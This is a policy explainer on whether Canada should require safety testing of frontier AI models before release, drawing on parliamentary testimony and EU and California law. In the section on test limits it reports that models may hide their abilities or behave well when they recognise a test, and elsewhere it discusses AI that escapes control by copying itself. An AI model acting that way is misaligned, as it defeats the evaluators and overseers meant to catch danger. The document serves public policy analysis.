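# Minimum safety requirements for advanced AI models before release in Canada

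## The question put to Parliament, and what Canadian law requires now

Minimum safety requirements for advanced AI models are conditions that a developer must meet before releasing a model to people outside the company. Politicians and researchers often call them guardrails. Some governments have begun to write such conditions into law, but Canada has not. As of December 2026, it has a voluntary code, a national strategy, a few bills, and rules for particular products that happen to contain AI.

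On February 2, 2026, Michael Barrett, a Conservative member from eastern Ontario, asked at the House of Commons ethics committee for the "minimum, non-negotiable safety guardrails" that Canada should have in place before it allows the deployment of advanced models. He had just heard three witnesses warn that AI could lead to human extinction, and he contrasted their warnings with the push by industry and government to commercialise AI faster (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence Number 025*, 2026).

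Barrett put the question to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on the most powerful AI. Aguirre spent most of his answer disputing the idea that safety and commercial success conflict, arguing that people hold back from using AI because they don't trust it. He then said it is crucial to have an external evaluation system, in which an independent agency or authority tests that an AI system is safe and reliable before it goes to market. When Barrett asked how that would come about, Aguirre outlined a procedure modelled on the approval of medicines. The company states what its product is supposed to do, explains to an outside authority how it does that safely, and gets approval before selling it.

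Aguirre's proposal is clear about who should check and when, but it doesn't specify what the authority would test for, what result would count as a pass, which models would have to go through the procedure, or what Canada could do about a California company that ignored it. The procedure also fits today's leading models badly because it starts from a stated purpose, and they have none. Their makers sell them for almost anything a person might do at a computer. Aguirre thinks this is a mistake and wants companies to build narrower tools, such as ones for detecting cancer or doing mathematics, so his guardrail is partly a proposal to change what the industry makes. Requirements for the models that exist now have to work without that change.

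David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal who testified alongside Aguirre, told the committee that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous, but "they cannot show that it is safe." If he is right, an authority of the kind Aguirre wants could reject a model but could never honestly certify one as safe. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, asked for a law that would bar companies from releasing products unless they proved that the products would not make bioweapons for terrorists or overthrow the Canadian government. He added that nobody currently knows how to give such guarantees. Read literally, his requirement would ban every leading model. The institute does want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humanity as a whole, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public accepts it. Banning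 the models already on sale would go much further than that, and further than the minimum Barrett had asked for.

Krueger's point is a weaker objection to a more modest requirement. A test that can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe, will still keep some dangerous models off the market if developers must run it and act on the result.

### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable when it is released. As the technology improves, a model that counted as frontier in 2024 may be unremarkable by 2026.

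An advanced AI model begins as a neural network, essentially a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text, computer code and images through the network and has it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. This stage can take months on many thousands of specialised chips. Abilities such as translating Cree or finding a bug in a program appear as the predictions improve, without anyone programming them in. This is what Krueger meant when he told the committee that these systems are "grown—not built".

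After this stage, the network is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. In a second stage, the developer trains it on examples of helpful answers, and then on many tasks with a reward for good results, such as code that runs correctly. The model also learns to refuse some requests during this stage. Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, a measure that lowers the risk from a model. Other safeguards are separate from the model, such as filters that scan conversations for signs of weapons work.

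Developers of frontier models learn what a new model can do mainly by testing it. They can't work this out from the design, the way an engineer can calculate from drawings roughly what load a bridge will bear. A government that wants to know what a model can do therefore has to run its own tests or see the results of someone else's.

Before releasing a new model, a company often deploys it internally, and its staff use it for their work, including work on the next model. Release takes one of two forms. Most leading American companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Other developers publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter.

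How a model is released determines how much its developer can fix afterward. A company that hosts its own model can change a filter overnight, suspend an account, or take the model down. These remedies are adequate for many faults, such as made-up legal citations, biased answers about job applicants, and excessive flattery, though they are less satisfactory for the people who encounter the faults first. A regulator could reasonably allow the release of a hosted model with such faults and require the company to monitor it and fix problems quickly.

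Other harms can't be undone. If a model tells someone how to make a dangerous pathogen, that person still has the instructions after the model is shut down. The developer of an open-weight model can't shut it down at all, because there are copies on machines the developer doesn't know about. A moderately skilled user can also train a copy to stop refusing harmful requests. Theft of the weights from a company's servers has much the same effect. Models that send messages and run code on computer networks by themselves can also do damage before people notice.

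The last good opportunity to act on harms of this sort comes before release, and in some cases earlier. Thieves can steal a model's weights, and the model can misbehave on its own, during internal deployment. A condition that takes effect only at public release comes too late for both risks.

### What Canada tried, and what it has

Canada came fairly close to having a general AI law. In June 2022, Justin Trudeau's government introduced Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy but included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as its third part. The Act would have applied to "high-impact" systems, which later regulations were to define. Companies responsible for these systems would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, keep records, publish a plain-language description of each system, and notify the minister if a system caused or was likely to cause material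 harm. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop offering a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Companies that broke the main duties could have been fined up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

The original bill, which predated ChatGPT by five months, did little to address frontier models. It defined harm as harm to individuals, such as injury, property damage or financial loss, a definition poorly suited to an attack on a power grid. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems. Before first putting such a system on the market, a developer would have had to assess its foreseeable bad effects, take measures against them, and test whether those measures worked. This is the closest Canada has come to a legal duty to test a frontier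 model before release. But the company would have done the assessment itself without needing approval from an outside body, and the amendments did not include Aguirre's independent authority.

Neither the amendments nor the rest of Bill C-27 became law. A Commons committee was still considering the bill when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on January 6, 2025, at Trudeau's request. Prorogation ends a session and kills the government bills that have not passed.

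What survived was the stopgap. In September 2023 Champagne had launched a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, meant to cover the years until the Act came into force. Companies that sign it undertake to work towards six outcomes:

- accountability
- safety
- fairness and equity
- transparency
- human oversight and monitoring
- validity and robustness

Some of the measures under these vague headings are quite specific. Under safety, developers commit to assessing foreseeable harms, including malicious use. Under validity and robustness, they commit to testing widely before deployment and having people attack the system to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Under accountability, developers of publicly available systems commit to several lines of defence, including third-party audits before release. A version of Aguirre's answer had therefore been on the government's website for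 more than two years when Barrett asked his question.

The code has no regulator and no penalties for companies that don't comply, and signatories have no duty to show an audit to the government. The first companies to sign included BlackBerry, Telus and the Toronto model developer Cohere, but not OpenAI, Google or Meta. The code was tolerable as a temporary measure until legislation passed, but it seems harder to accept now that there is no legislation to replace it.

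Prime Minister Mark Carney's government set out its own approach on June 4, 2026, in a national strategy called "AI for All". It is mainly an economic plan, with targets of $200 billion in additional growth and 250,000 AI-related jobs over five years, and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. On safety, the government promised stronger protection of personal information, including against deepfakes, an online safety regime for users of social media and chatbots, and more transparency about AI. It also promised to expand the ability of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body set up in 2024, to evaluate models. Ministers and Aguirre both hold that Canadians will take up AI only if they trust it, but they draw different conclusions. Aguirre would require companies to get approval before selling AI. The government said it would carry out evaluations but did not announce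 any requirement that developers submit models for evaluation or wait for the results.

The same caution applies to legislation that has followed or may follow from these promises. Bill C-34, which relates to the protection of children and people in crisis, has not become law, so it is not binding.

### Rules for products, and the gap above them

Tegmark told the ethics committee that Canada has less regulation on AI than on sandwiches. That is wrong as a description of the whole field. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports that at a press conference in Vancouver on November 10, 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon objected to people who say there is no regulation. He said a company cannot develop an AI medical device and simply release it, because the device still needs approval.

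He is right about medical devices. Health Canada sorts them into four classes by risk, and a manufacturer needs a licence before selling anything above the lowest class. In 2025 the department published guidance on the evidence it expects when a device relies on machine learning. Some AI must therefore already satisfy an outside authority before release.

Canada's medical device rules generally don't cover frontier models, because the Food and Drugs Act defines a device by the purpose for which a company makes, sells or represents it. Software marketed for spotting tumours in scans is a medical device. A chatbot marketed for general use, with terms of use that advise people to see a doctor, is generally not, even if many Canadians ask it about their symptoms.

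Other existing rules also bind the organizations that use AI rather than its developers. A Treasury Board directive requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into service, but the assessment covers only that use. The federal banking regulator's guideline on the models that banks rely on, including AI, takes effect in May 2027 and binds the banks. Privacy law does apply directly to AI developers, because they collect personal information to train their models, but it protects that information and does not address whether the finished model can help someone attack a water plant. After a disaster, there would be lawsuits and perhaps prosecutions under general law. Aguirre also wants clearer liability, with developers sharing responsibility for systems that users cannot properly control. The prospect of paying damages may make companies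 more careful, but it does not require them to test their models.

Solomon did not claim that the product rules solve this. He called developments at the frontier "a real concern" and described the alignment problem as a system that people expect to do one thing but that "goes rogue and does something else". At home, he pointed to legislation he has tabled on deleting personal data, taking down deepfakes and stopping surveillance pricing (the use of people's data to set the prices they see), a planned digital regulator with "teeth", and another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Abroad, he and Carney have proposed a Technology Stability Board, where governments would work together on model testing, incident reporting and model release. It is modelled on the body through which countries coordinate financial regulation. Canada and Germany have also put $150 million into a project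 led by Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist, to build an AI that by design cannot go rogue.

The tabled measures that Solomon listed deal with personal data, fake images and prices, not the problem he had just described. The rest is funding or negotiation. Some of this could still matter a good deal in time. The research money might produce better methods, and Parliament might give the regulator powers over frontier models.

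As of December 2026, no Canadian law requires a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it, or to show the results of any tests to the government, an independent expert or the public. A developer that found something alarming could still release the model in Canada without breaking any AI safety rule. Tegmark's complaint in February that such products can legally be sold without predeployment testing was accurate and still is, though his broader line about sandwiches was imprecise.

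### The committee's unfinished report

Barrett's question was part of a formal study that the ethics committee authorised in September 2025. Such studies normally end in a report with recommendations to the government, but this one has been slow. Solomon testified on February 5, three days after Aguirre, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence Number 026* (2026). The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026) reported that by late April the chair, John Brassard, was blaming competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship for the lack of attention to AI.

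On May 28, Marie-Hélène Gaudreau, a Bloc Québécois member, asked whether the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics could table its draft report before the government released its strategy the following week. She said the draft contained many important recommendations. Brassard confirmed that members already had it, but a study of lobbying was taking up the available meetings, and he thought the committee would probably get to the draft in the fall (the committee's *Evidence Number 043*, 2026). Carney launched the strategy, "AI for All," a week later without the committee's report.

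The committee returned to its AI study on October 7, 2026, but appears not to have presented a report since. Draft committee reports are confidential, so any recommendations members may be considering on testing before release are not public.

Two other parliamentary committees have finished work on different AI questions. The Commons heritage committee called in April for clear, standardised labels on AI-generated content, according to CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026). The Senate human rights committee studied AI between February and May, concentrating on jobs, workplace surveillance and discrimination. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the absence of meaningful accountability mechanisms among the committee's concerns.

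The subject has become harder for Parliament to put off. In September, the heads of some of the largest AI companies were calling for action on the risks despite vehement opposition from US President Donald Trump (The Canadian Press, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*, 2026). On December 1, Legree reported interest across party lines in a new standing committee devoted solely to AI (*MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*, 2026).

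## Deciding which requirements are non-negotiable

Barrett asked for requirements that were both "minimum" and "non-negotiable". Every requirement gives some company a reason to ask for an exception, so a list that Parliament means to enforce without exceptions has to be short. Whoever drafts it needs a rule for leaving requirements out, even important ones.

### Three meanings of "non-negotiable"

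Barrett could have meant that no company gets a waiver, that nobody may weigh the requirement against economic benefit, or that a model stays off the market until its developer meets the requirement, and each reading would produce a different law.

Suppose Parliament wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. If "non-negotiable" means no waivers, every frontier developer would have to test its models for this risk, but a company could still release a model after a bad result if it thought the benefits outweighed the risks. If it means no trade-offs, the law would limit how much help any model may give, however useful the model is to drug companies, though the government might enforce the limit only with fines after release. If it means no release until the condition is met, the developer would have to wait while someone checked its results, but that person might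 still weigh benefits against risks, and cabinet might be able to exempt companies it favoured.

In the House of Commons' *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Tegmark wants AI companies, like drug makers, to be required to show that a product does more good than harm before they sell it. This test allows serious harms if the benefits are greater, which is why doctors can give cancer patients some very toxic drugs. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law professor at the University of Calgary, thinks some risks shouldn't be weighed against benefits at all. She told a Senate committee in April that AI law needs some "no-go zones", because risk management "assumes we're okay with a certain error rate" (Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026)).

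Waivers are easier to rule out than trade-offs, because a requirement that a company can safely skip doesn't belong in a minimum. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He pointed out in the House of Commons' *Evidence of meeting #19 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* that a model that helps with drug discovery may also help someone develop dangerous compounds. A law against any such help would rule out a lot of useful biology. Parliament could forbid something narrower, such as releasing a model that gives an untrained person serious help with a weapon even with its safeguards on. But it would have to decide how much help is serious, which means weighing benefits against risks itself. It could still prevent each company from weighing them again whenever it has a model to sell.

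### A test for what belongs in the minimum

A requirement should have to meet four conditions to get on the list:

- The harm it addresses is severe and hard to reverse.
- Action after release would come too late.
- The market will not supply the safeguard.
- Someone can check compliance before release.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, makes the clearest argument for the first. In the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026), he says that the world eventually recovers from a nuclear meltdown, but with smarter-than-human AI "we may not get a second chance". Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, and that method fails if the first accident is bad enough.

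The threshold for severity should be lower than extinction, because otherwise the whole list would depend on a forecast that many people reject. An engineered disease that kills thousands is severe and irreversible, whatever one's views on superintelligence. So is a teenager's suicide after encouragement from a chatbot, and a product with millions of users can repeat that harm many times. The definition of severe harm should therefore include individual harms that accumulate.

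The condition about timing is separate from the one about severity, because a harm can be permanent for its victims even when a quick fix would prevent most later cases. The argument for acting before release is strongest where no fix would be possible. Krueger said in September that people could still unplug a rogue AI system today, but that once one had copied itself widely, "we wouldn't even know which computers to shut down" (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *‘State of emergency’*).

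Aguirre told the ethics committee that two heads of AI companies said at Davos in January that they would like to slow down but couldn't because their rivals would keep going. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, publicly called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. The Canadian Press reported that Amodei also wanted the US government to loosen antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety. One would expect this if none of them felt able to act alone.

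Companies sometimes restrict the release of a model even when no law requires it. In April, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release and gave it only to a few organizations. David Lie, a computer engineering professor at the University of Toronto, told the Senate human rights committee that this was responsible in some ways but left everyone else unable to assess the danger (Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026)). Anthropic's decision also doesn't bind the next company to build such a model, which may judge the risk differently.

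There is a serious objection to the last condition, that someone can check compliance. If Parliament required only what it can check today, it might reward the industry for never developing better checks. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, told senators that nuclear regulators demand a detailed case for why a reactor is safe before they license it, and that nobody knows how to write one for superintelligent AI. In his view, nobody has an incentive to learn how until governments regulate. Aguirre made much the same point about testing, saying that evaluators have no customers without a legal requirement.

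Parliament can partly answer this objection by requiring the best tests available and letting a regulator raise the standard as methods improve. Requiring proof that nobody can produce would amount to a ban, and if Parliament intends that, members should vote on it openly as a ban.

### What the advocates want

Besides outside evaluation and clearer liability, Aguirre asked for "meaningful human control" of all AI systems. He suggested building an off-switch into the specialised chips that run them. He mentioned child safety testing as one possible first step.

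Tegmark would also start with children, partly because protecting them is popular across parties. He wants "quick clinical trials" before a company can offer children a new chatbot or AI companion. Once that precedent exists, he would add requirements covering national security risks, such as help with bioweapons. He told the committee that he was not asking for a pause on AI.

According to the House of Commons transcript, Krueger wanted developers to stop building more powerful systems immediately. He thought the most reliable way to ensure this was to stop making AI chips and to stop building and maintaining the factories that produce them. By September he was calling for an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium" on frontier development. He also made a smaller request in February, which would fit much better into a law about releases. He wanted independent experts to see how a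 company had trained its model, on what data, with which safeguards, and how it monitored use.

Tessari L'Allié asked the government to make AI a cabinet-level priority, lead global talks towards a treaty, prepare Canada for attacks and job losses, and hold public hearings across the country. None of these requests is a condition for releasing a model. He favours ordinary legislation more than some of the others do, and called Bill C-34's rules for chatbots an important first step whose effect depends on the details (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)).

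Bengio's public position is closer to the government's language. "Safety is the only way that we can truly reap the benefits of AI," he told a meeting in Ottawa in June, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. In October he and Geoffrey Hinton joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). If the AI that his non-profit, LawZero, is developing works as intended, regulators could reasonably demand more than they can now.

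In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) credits ControlAI's lobbying with bringing about a series of hearings in Parliament that included Leahy, Bourgon, Tegmark, Aguirre and Krueger. There is nothing improper about that, and it doesn't weaken their arguments. But these witnesses were not a random sample of experts, so the number who are alarmed is poor evidence of how alarmed the field is.

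### The proposal to ban superintelligence

At the ethics committee in December 2025, Leahy asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, start negotiating an international ban, and prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil (House of Commons' *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). More than 30 MPs and senators from several parties have since signed a ControlAI statement in favour of an international ban, according to the AI Governance Tracker.

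Some legislators in Britain and the United States also support a ban on superintelligence, but no government has endorsed one. In September, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked their prime minister to back a private member's bill for a ban, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The same month, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban and a pause on advanced AI development until guidelines are in place (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

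Advocates of a ban on superintelligence define the term differently, and the definition affects whether the ban could ever end. Aguirre defines superintelligence by ability alone, so his ban could end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Leahy's definition also includes being able to act beyond human oversight and control. Nobody could ever show that a superintelligence in this sense was controllable, because a controllable system wouldn't count as one, so no scientific progress could end a ban based on this definition.

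Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer who co-leads the cybersecurity and data protection group at Gowling WLG, told the committee that he could not define superintelligence and doubted that a moratorium on something nobody can define would be wise. Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI safety firm Conjecture with Leahy, would partly avoid this problem by regulating the abilities that lead up to superintelligence, such as AI that carries out AI research without human oversight. Inspectors could at least measure how many people a company needs to develop its next model. But Alfour also said that AI systems good at hacking and manipulation already exist, so a strict limit on those abilities would apply to models people use today.

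The ban would also come too late if it applied only at release. If its supporters are right about the danger, a superintelligent system could escape its developer's control before the developer tried to sell it. A ban on development in Canada would miss the companies most likely to build such a system, which are mainly American and Chinese. An unnamed policy adviser at the June meeting in Ottawa said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development tomorrow, "nothing would happen." The danger could still be real, and Canada's limited influence is an argument for seeking a treaty with other countries.

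### The case for voluntary rules and faster adoption

Canadian businesses have disagreed even about voluntary rules. Tobi Lütke, who runs Shopify, rejected the 2023 federal code, writing, "We don't need more referees in Canada. We need more builders." The Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents technology companies, backed the code that year.

A serious objection to minimum requirements is that smaller companies may not be able to afford them. A large testing programme costs a company with a few hundred employees nearly as much as it costs Google. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, said in September that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the bar and then "pull up the ladder behind them". He also objected to people quoting a 10% chance of extinction as though they had measured it. Cohere has an obvious interest in this debate, but so do the American companies, and France's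 finance minister has also said that calls to slow down serve the leading companies. Applying the minimum only to the most capable models would partly answer the objection, because it would spare most Canadian companies. Gomez's complaint would still be a good reason not to let the leading developers write the tests.

Mark Schaan, a senior federal official, has made the fullest case for the government's approach, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He argued that the voluntary code lets companies show their customers that they test their systems, that technical standards can help further with this, and that existing regulators can deal with AI in the fields they already know. He said it was an assumption that only a general AI law could produce good outcomes. Guilmain, too, would rather adjust existing laws where regulators find gaps than write a separate AI act. Martin Kwan, a legal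 scholar, warned the Senate human rights committee that rules like the European Union's might bring American trade retaliation.

Schaan's argument applies well to a bank choosing software to assess loans. The bank can ask about testing or take its business elsewhere, and it answers to its own regulator. The argument is much weaker for a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, because most of the victims would never have been customers.

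Aguirre's reply to those who want faster adoption is that distrust is holding it back. This argument has the same limitation. He offered the committee no figures, and companies also put off buying AI because of cost or a lack of skilled staff. If he is right, though, developers already have a commercial reason to make their products reliable, and the government has less reason to force them to. The argument works best for faults that users notice, such as invented facts or an agent that deletes files. A buyer who trusts a model completely may not know that it could help a stranger make a pathogen, so the case for a requirement covering that kind of danger has to rest on the harm to third parties.

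### Critics who put present harms first

Other critics think Parliament should begin with the damage AI is already doing. When Tessari L'Allié warned the ethics committee about smarter-than-human systems, Barrett answered that "very real and serious challenges" such as suicides and sexual deepfakes of children might have to come first. Kwan told senators that many job losses will be permanent and that Canada's human rights commitments oblige it to protect work. Lie wants protection for children, human responsibility for major decisions, and more transparency. Laidlaw considers privacy law the foundation because "AI runs on data." Guilmain would focus on riskier systems in areas such as biometrics, employment and justice.

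These critics can fairly say that the inclusion test favours sudden disasters, some of which have never happened, over slow harms with identifiable victims. A biased hiring system harms applicants one at a time, and a regulator can order the employer to stop using it, so it is unlikely to meet the condition about timing. Job losses are even less likely to qualify, because they often result from a model working well and no regulator could learn from a test before release how many people employers will dismiss.

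The test sorts harms by when the law has to act, not by how much they matter. Privacy and employment law can still deal with bias after release, and Parliament may well decide that fixing those laws is more urgent. The conflict is over legislative time, and AI has had very little of it. Bourgon told the committee that "we're allowed to have many problems at once," but Parliament can't pass many bills at once. Tegmark's plan to start with children's products is attractive partly because it would give both camps something they want.

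### If tests cannot show that a model is safe

Krueger's objection that tests can show danger but not safety is logically sound, because testers try a limited set of situations and users will create others. In September he went further, saying that tests "basically don't work" because an AI system can behave well or hide its abilities during tests. Bourgon also told the committee that model outputs have begun to include remarks that a situation looks like a test. These claims cast more doubt on a good result than on a bad one, because a model that gives testers working help with a weapon must be capable of it.

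A pass is stronger evidence of safety when the test catches more of the dangerous models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of new models are dangerous, that the test catches 80% of those, and that safe models always pass. Out of 100 models, 4 dangerous ones and 80 safe ones would pass, so a pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 5%. If models learned to hide what they can do and the test caught only 20% of the dangerous ones, 16 dangerous models would pass along with the 80 safe ones. A model that passed would still have about a 17% chance of being dangerous, so the pass would be very weak evidence of safety.

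Krueger's February objection rules out certainty, but regulators of medicines and aircraft don't have certainty either. His September objection is more damaging because it suggests that the catch rate is low and falling. Nobody knows the rate for models that might conceal their behaviour. A regulator should therefore give a pass less weight when the model has an incentive to conceal its behaviour, and should never call a passing model "safe".

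The history of thalidomide, which Tegmark raised with the committee, is a useful precedent. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration who was born in British Columbia, kept the drug off the American market. She refused approval because the company's evidence of safety was too thin, although she had no test proving that the drug caused birth defects. Canada approved it and left it on sale for about three months after its West German maker had withdrawn it. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, not over 100,000 in North America as Tegmark said. He also said that this happened because nobody regulated medicines and that the FDA was created as a result, but the agency already existed.

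An AI regulator could take Kelsey's position even if Krueger is right. A law can put the burden on the developer and let the regulator refuse a release when the testing was careless or incomplete. It can also require measures that don't depend on the model's honesty, such as protecting the weights from theft and giving outside experts the training records. Such a law would also create the demand for better tests that Aguirre says is missing.

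This would not satisfy Krueger. If he is right that more powerful systems are likely to escape human control within a few years, a release law would stop some dangerous models but miss the one that mattered most. Alfour made a related complaint when an MP asked him about the Canadian AI Safety Institute, saying that countries now have to act as well as measure. A minimum that included tests without specifying what happens after a bad result would deserve that criticism.

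### The candidates compared

The table applies the four conditions to the proposals from the hearings and to several requirements that follow from how developers build and release models.

| Candidate requirement | Severe and hard to reverse? | Too late after release? | Market will not supply it? | Checkable before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, with a fixed consequence for a bad result | Yes: weapons, major cyberattacks | Yes for weapons help and open weights; less so for some hosted uses | Largely: most victims are not customers | Yes, though a pass is not proof of safety |
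| Tests of how a model behaves on its own | Possibly the worst harm; likelihood disputed | Yes, if a model can copy itself | Partly: buyers notice common faults, not rare ones | Weakly, if the model recognises the test |
| Safeguards against misuse | Yes, for the same harms as dangerous capabilities | Partly for hosted models; yes for open weights | Partly | Yes for hosted models; users can strip them from open ones |
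| Protection of weights from theft | Yes: thieves can remove safeguards | Yes, and theft can happen before release | Partly: companies guard their secrets, perhaps not well enough | Yes, by inspection |
| Protections for children and people in crisis | Yes for each victim; grows with use | Partly: fixes help later users | Disputed: attention pays, but scandals and lawsuits cost | Partly: short trials miss slow effects |
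| Evaluation by an independent body | Depends on what it evaluates | Depends on what it evaluates | Yes, on Aguirre's account | Yes |
| Proof that benefits outweigh harms | Covers minor harms too | Varies | Partly | Perhaps for a narrow product; hardly for a general one |
| Meaningful human control | Yes | Yes, once control is lost | Partly | A shutdown drill, yes; "meaningful" needs a definition |
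| Clearer liability | Covers severe harms | No: it works mainly after harm | Yes: companies rarely volunteer for it | Only indirectly, for example through insurance |
| Training and safeguard records open to independent experts | Indirectly | Partly | Yes: companies publish less than they used to | Yes |
| Checks for bias and privacy | Often serious; usually correctable, except leaked data | Usually not | Partly | Partly: much depends on the use |
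| Protection against job losses | Serious and possibly permanent | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Ban on superintelligence until shown safe | Yes, if the warnings are right | Yes, and release may itself be too late | Yes: companies are racing | Not without an agreed definition |
| Halt to more powerful models | Yes, if the warnings are right | Yes, and release may itself be too late | Yes: companies are racing | Chips can be counted, but this is a limit on development |

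## What other governments already require before release

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have passed laws that apply to frontier models. Canadian drafters could copy from any of them, and most of the companies Canada would want to regulate already have to comply with at least one. Under each law, a developer must assess its model's most serious risks and share at least part of the result with someone outside the company, but it does not need permission to release the model.

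### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heavier duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this class once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

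The Act describes these duties quite briefly. Developers must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess systemic risks and reduce them
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

Companies must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the conditions for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. They plan large training runs months ahead, so the Commission should normally receive this notice well before release.

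Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Cohere also signed, though the safety chapter applies to it only if it makes a model with systemic risk.

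A company that follows the Code first writes a safety framework, which sets out what levels of risk it would find unacceptable. For each new model, it then examines at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; major cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation of people. It tests the model, adds safeguards, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its own framework. It has promised not to release the model if the risk is unacceptable. If it does go ahead, it gives the AI Office a report of the evidence by release day. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the company submits an interim one on time.

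The Code also expects independent outside evaluators to test the model, which is the closest any of these regimes comes to what Aguirre asked for. A company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception would be easy to abuse, but it is hard to avoid while so few organizations can do the work. Without it, a shortage of evaluators would stop releases for reasons unrelated to safety.

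A company can release its model once it has sent in its report, without waiting for a reply. The Commission's main powers apply after release. It can demand documents, test the model itself or hire experts to do so, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could work well against a company that hosts its own model, but a recall would achieve much less with an open-weight model.

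### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of frontier models, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers only catastrophic risk, which according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* means more than 50 deaths and serious injuries, or over US$1 billion in property losses. The model has to bring this about by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack, doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, or evading control. The harm must also come from a single incident, so the definition would exclude a chatbot that encouraged many teenagers to kill themselves, one at a time. If Canada copied this definition, it would need separate rules for that kind of harm.

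The main duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above US$500 million. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, they must publish a safety framework, publish transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, what it does about that risk, and how it protects the model's weights. The transparency report on each new model has to summarise the risk assessment and state to what extent, if any, outside evaluators were involved.

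The law lets a company publish these reports either before or when it releases a model, although the bill-tracking service LegiPlex describes them as due before deployment. Publishing at release gives outsiders no time to read the report first.

SB 53 also requires a company to follow the framework it has published, which gives it more force than a pure disclosure law. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, releasing one anyway is illegal. But the company sets that level itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

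SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. The state may therefore learn of a dangerous model before the public can use it, though the office has no power to act on the summaries.

The penalties are small. According to BillTrack50, another tracking service, the state attorney general can seek up to US$1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Under the European rules, a company with revenue of US$20 billion could be fined up to US$600 million.

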